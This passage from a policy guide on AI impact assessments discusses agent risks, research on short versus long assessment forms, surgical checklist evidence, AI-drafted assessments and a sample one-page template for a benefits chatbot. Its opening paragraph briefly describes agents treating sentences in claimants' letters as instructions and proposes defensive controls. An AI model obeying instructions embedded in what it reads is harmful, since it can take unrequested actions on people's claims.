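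Outside influence on an agent can be harder to spot than the agent's influence on others. An agent that reads claimants' letters may treat a sentence in a letter as an instruction, whether or not the writer meant it as one. The agency can limit the damage by letting the agent act only on the claim the letter belongs to. It could also record which request led to each action, and raise an alarm when an action has no matching request.

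Agents also complicate the question of who can stop the system. Unlike a chatbot, an agent may leave a task half done when someone switches it off. If it has withdrawn an old claim but not yet submitted the new one, the claimant has neither. The agency could require the agent to submit the new claim first where the rules allow it. Whoever stops the agent should get a list of unfinished tasks for caseworkers to complete that day.

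## How to keep an assessment template short

Even a template with thirteen good questions can produce a thirty-page assessment if every answer is long. A long assessment takes more time to fill in and review, and the reviewer can miss an important answer among routine ones. A reviewer with one hour has 34 seconds for each of the 106 questions on Canada's form, but would have more than four and a half minutes for each question on a thirteen-question form.

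### What researchers have measured

There is little evidence on how long a form takes to fill in, since even the Australian pilot measured elapsed days instead of hours of work.

The evidence on reading is better. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared a short card with a fuller report in a trial with 235 people. The trial used two supermarket systems, a checkout that recognises faces and a camera that reads number plates. Each participant read a card about one system and a report about the other, then wrote an email for or against each. The times below include both reading and writing, and the email scores are out of 5.

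| | Time with report | Time with card | Email score with report | Email score with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance experts | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 2.31 | 3.59 |
| AI developers | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 2.17 | 3.53 |
| US public | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 1.91 | 2.92 |

The card did better with all three groups, but it also had a different layout, with grids showing who faced each risk, so the trial can't separate the effect of length from the effect of design. Two of the paper's authors scored the emails without knowing which document each writer had used. They scored for clear, specific arguments because neither system had a correct decision to score against. One developer found the card so simple that "there may be something missing in the big picture". The paper doesn't recommend replacing reports with cards when an organisation has to prove compliance.

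*Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by the same team, tested a template that its users helped to design. Fourteen AI practitioners and 6 compliance experts helped revise a draft in 30-minute sessions. The researchers then produced a finished report on an app that monitors how employees behave in meetings. Another 8 practitioners and 5 compliance experts rated this report on 12 statements, along with a baseline version that had nearly the same content in a more conventional structure.

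The raters thought the new report gave more of the information that the EU AI Act, NIST's risk framework and an international standard call for. They also thought it covered the system's parts and impacts more broadly. Both versions scored well on ease of use. One statement was about benefits, which the baseline didn't list, so the new report had an automatic advantage on that statement.

The study measured neither time nor the quality of decisions. The raters judged how easy the template was to fill in, but none of them filled it in for the study. The researchers had filled it in using two other practitioners' answers to a list of 32 prompts. The paper describes the raters as new participants, but the ages, degrees and specialisms of the eight practitioners almost exactly match those of the first eight co-designers. If some were the same people, they were partly rating their own work.

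In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) studied how a form affects the people who fill it in. In one 80-minute class, 38 students worked in small teams to assess an imagined video chatbot. Each team used Canada's form, Microsoft's template or a form from the US CIO Council, a group of federal technology chiefs. Afterwards, half the students changed which value, such as fairness or safety, they considered most urgent for their product. No group discussed the product without a form, so the discussion alone could explain some of this change.

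Five of the 14 students who used Microsoft's template added stereotyping to their main concerns, and nobody who used the other forms did. Several who used the US form, the only one that asked about people under 18, began to worry about children. Deleting a question can therefore remove the only prompt for a real concern, so it is worth checking first whether any plausible answer would change the decision, a control or a monitoring item.

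Students complained about vague questions and questions that didn't apply to their product, but also about missing subjects such as accessibility. A shorter form would fix only some of these problems. Teams stopped when they finished or when the class ended, so the study can't show how long each form takes. It also didn't test the quality of decisions.

None of these three studies tested whether reviewers miss a serious risk in a long form. An agency could plant the same flaw, such as a control with no owner, in a long and a short version of one assessment and give each version to different reviewers. If 50% of reviewers would find the flaw in the long version and 70% in the short one, the agency would need about 93 reviewers per version for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Few agencies have that many, so a central body such as OMB would be better placed to run the test.

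### What surgical checklists suggest

Surgery offers much more data on what happens when organisations adopt a short form. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality in a global population* (2009) tested a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization at eight hospitals in eight cities. Harvard Medical School's *simple surgical checklist cuts deaths 40 percent* calls it a "two-minute checklist". Among other things, the surgical team confirms the patient's identity, the procedure and the part of the body. According to a summary by NEJM, the medical journal that published the study, the study covered 3,733 operations before the hospitals adopted the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, or from about 56 deaths to about 32.

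The Canadian province of Ontario then required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, in three-month periods before and after adoption. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance, and complications barely changed. The results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so a modest benefit is possible, but a halving of deaths like the one in 2009 is very unlikely.

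Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. But a completed checklist doesn't show that the team stopped and talked. An editorial published with Urbach and colleagues' study doubted these figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. The study cites a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. Deaths there fell only among patients with complete checklists, though staff may complete fewer checklists in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die.

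Researchers from the 2009 and Ontario studies debated the evidence in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (Urbach, Dimick and colleagues, 2019). Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, who worked on the 2009 study, argued that how hospitals introduce the checklist matters. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22% at hospitals that completed a coaching and team-training programme. David Urbach and Justin Dimick replied that deaths did not fall statewide, and that hospitals that complete such a programme probably differ from the rest in other ways. Haynes and Gawande accepted that motivated teams are most likely to use the checklist well.

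For AI assessments, this suggests that a short form isn't enough if people fill it in without using it. A reviewer would learn very little from a 98% completion rate, and could learn more by choosing one monitoring item and asking its owner for last week's result and what they would do if it doubled.

None of the surgical studies compared a short checklist with a long one, so they can't show whether shorter is better. Urbach and colleagues cite a much larger set of checklists, covering care from before the operation until discharge, that had results similar to the 2009 study's.

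The comparison with surgery has other limits. A surgical team confirms familiar steps together just before each operation, while an AI team may write one assessment a year and has to look for harms that nobody has listed. A surgical checklist is closer to a weekly monitoring list than to the assessment behind it. Hospitals can also count deaths, but the benefits agency can't see most of the people who never apply.

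### Ways to shorten a form

If screening takes one hour and a full assessment takes eight, screening saves time overall when more than one in eight uses stop at that stage. A wrong screening answer can remove every later check, so a use that stops there should still have an owner, one monitoring item and a review date.

Conditional questions appear only after a particular answer. They could have helped the students who assessed a general-purpose chatbot and found parts of their forms irrelevant. But one wrong answer can hide a whole group of questions. The benefits agency, whose claimants are adults, might answer that children don't use its chatbot, even though a teenager who cares for a disabled parent may well use it. The agency would then never see the questions about children. "Don't know" should open the follow-up questions, and the reviewer's copy should list every group that the form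 skipped.

Reusing privacy and security reviews saves staff from answering the same questions twice, but those reviews had a different purpose. The agency's privacy review might require staff to delete transcripts after 30 days, while its twice-yearly calls to past users depend on records from up to six months earlier. Someone who reads only "privacy: approved" on the form would miss this conflict. The form should give the review's date, the system version it covered and the conclusion the agency relies on.

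Guidance can go in a separate document, but people may not open it. Johnson and Heidari gave students Microsoft's template without its separate guide, and one student complained that terms such as safety and reliability were not well defined. A definition that could change the answer should stay next to the question. The agency's form needs to define wrong advice, but guidance on organising a risk workshop can go in the separate document.

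Limits on answer length force the writer to choose what matters. The card in the 2025 trial used phrases of at most 8 to 11 words. But a strict limit can lead the writer to cut the conditions that make a statement true. If "Error rate 1%" is replaced with "10 errors in 1,000 English test conversations", the reviewer can see how large the test was and that it covered only English. If the form allows only three risks, it should also have a space for the first risk the team left out and the reason.

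Shared assessments work best for parts that are the same across services. Suppose a city uses one language model for ten enquiry services, and a full assessment takes eight hours. Ten separate assessments would take 80 hours. A six-hour shared assessment of the model and its supplier, plus two hours for each service, would take 26 hours. But an error in the shared part would affect all ten services, so that part deserves a more careful review than a single assessment would get. The harms, controls and alarm thresholds should stay separate for each service, because wrong advice about library hours is much less serious than wrong advice about benefits.

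### Drafts written by AI

A language model can fill in even a long form in minutes. Six participants in the co-design study wanted automated tools to help complete the report. The paper describes tools that suggest affected groups, unintended uses and additional risks for experts to review. This is a sensible use of AI because a team can quickly reject a bad suggestion and may find a harm it had missed.

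The main danger is text that reads well but contains little information. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and Karlstrøm, 2026) provides indirect evidence from another field. It compared AI and expert reviews of 58 published articles from a department at the University of Sheffield. The models' scores agreed moderately well with the experts' scores, even when the models saw only the title and abstract, so the study concludes that the scores were guesses rather than evaluations. The models' written reports were also less insightful than the experts'. An AI-drafted risk rating could likewise look reasonable without anyone having examined the system.

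In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models attempted a qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. OpenAI's GPT-4o then graded the answers of three models and gave each a higher score than the human examiners did. Its grading broadly matched theirs on style and language but not on legal substance. If an agency used one model to write an assessment and another to approve it, the second model could overrate the assessment in the same way.

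Both studies used models from 2024 and early 2025, and current models would probably do better. But even an excellent model can't determine whether the head of enquiries has permission to switch off the chatbot unless someone supplies that information. If nobody does, a fluent draft can hide the fact that it's missing.

Reviewers can detect stock phrases like those in the Veterans Affairs inventory by replacing the system's name with another and checking whether the answer still fits. An answer such as "Seven errors in 300 conversations will make us reread the advice" would fit very few other systems. The scoring rules in the card trial similarly gave the lowest score to vague emails that could apply to any AI system.

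AI drafts can also move work from the writer to the reviewers. Suppose a model cuts the writing time from eight hours to one but produces 15 pages instead of 3. If five reviewers each need four minutes a page, the extra 12 pages take them four hours in total. The agency still saves three hours, but reviewers can more easily miss something in the longer document. AI drafts should therefore have the same length limits as human ones. Staff should supply the names, the decisions and a source for every number.

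### A one-page template

The agency fills in this page only after deciding that it is entitled to use the system. The example below has about 300 words. R, C and A stand for risk, control and assumption. The name and approval terms are invented.

| Part | Entry for the benefits chatbot |
|---|---|
| System and limits | Answers questions about benefits in about 20,000 conversations a week, in English, using a rented model. It may not tell anyone that they don't qualify, or submit or withdraw a claim. |
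| Top risks | R1: wrong advice stops an eligible person from claiming (10 cases in 1,000 tests). R2: someone withdraws a valid claim on the chatbot's advice (none in 1,000 tests, so up to 0.3%). R3: staff see health details they don't need. |
| Controls | C1, for R1: a link to the form and a caseworker's call within two working days. C2, for R2: a filter blocks advice to withdraw a claim. C3, for R3: only trained graders can open transcripts. |
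| Assumptions | A1: wrong advice stays near 1%. A2: the reference text matches the law. A3: the provider doesn't change the model unannounced. |
| Monitoring items | R1, A1: 7 errors in 300 conversations; weekly; head of enquiries; reread and, if they share a cause, switch off affected answers. C1: over 5% of calls late; weekly; caseworker manager; move staff. A2: text and law differ; monthly and at each rule change; policy editor; block answers. C2, A3: new version, or unusual changes on 200 fixed questions; nightly; technical lead; repeat launch tests. C3: yearly access audit by the privacy team. |
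| Reassessment triggers | A new model version, benefit or language, or a complaint about an unlisted harm. |
| Approval | Maria Lind approves use for 12 months and accepts wrong advice in about 1% of conversations, or 200 a week. The head of enquiries can stop the chatbot at any time. |

The codes help a reviewer find gaps. Every control and assumption should appear again under monitoring items, or the page should include a reason for leaving it out. C2 appears there, but the nightly check tests the filter only if some of the 200 questions are about withdrawing a claim, so someone has to confirm that the set includes such questions.

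A tidy page can still contain a bad threshold. If the alarm went off at 70 errors instead of 7, all the codes would still match, so the reviewer should open the test report and check the calculation behind at least the most serious risk.

### When one page is not enough

The agency should attach its test report, including the definition of an error, and any privacy or security review that the page relies on. It should also keep the full list of risks, since three spaces won't hold them all. Some systems need more:

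| Situation | What to attach |
|---|---|
| Several uses with different harms | A page for each use, and a shared page about the model and supplier |
| An agent that can take many kinds of action | A list of its permissions and the actions that need approval |
| Possible catastrophic or irreversible harm | The full argument for accepting the risk, the evidence behind it and an independent review |
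| A legal duty to complete a particular assessment | That assessment |
| Experts who disagree about the evidence | A short statement from each side |

The first page should contain everything that could change the reviewer's decision, and the attachments should provide the evidence. A busy reviewer may never see that the filter fails in long conversations if this appears only on page 14 of a security review. Whoever attaches a document should copy its most serious unresolved finding onto the first page, and shorten something else if there isn't room.
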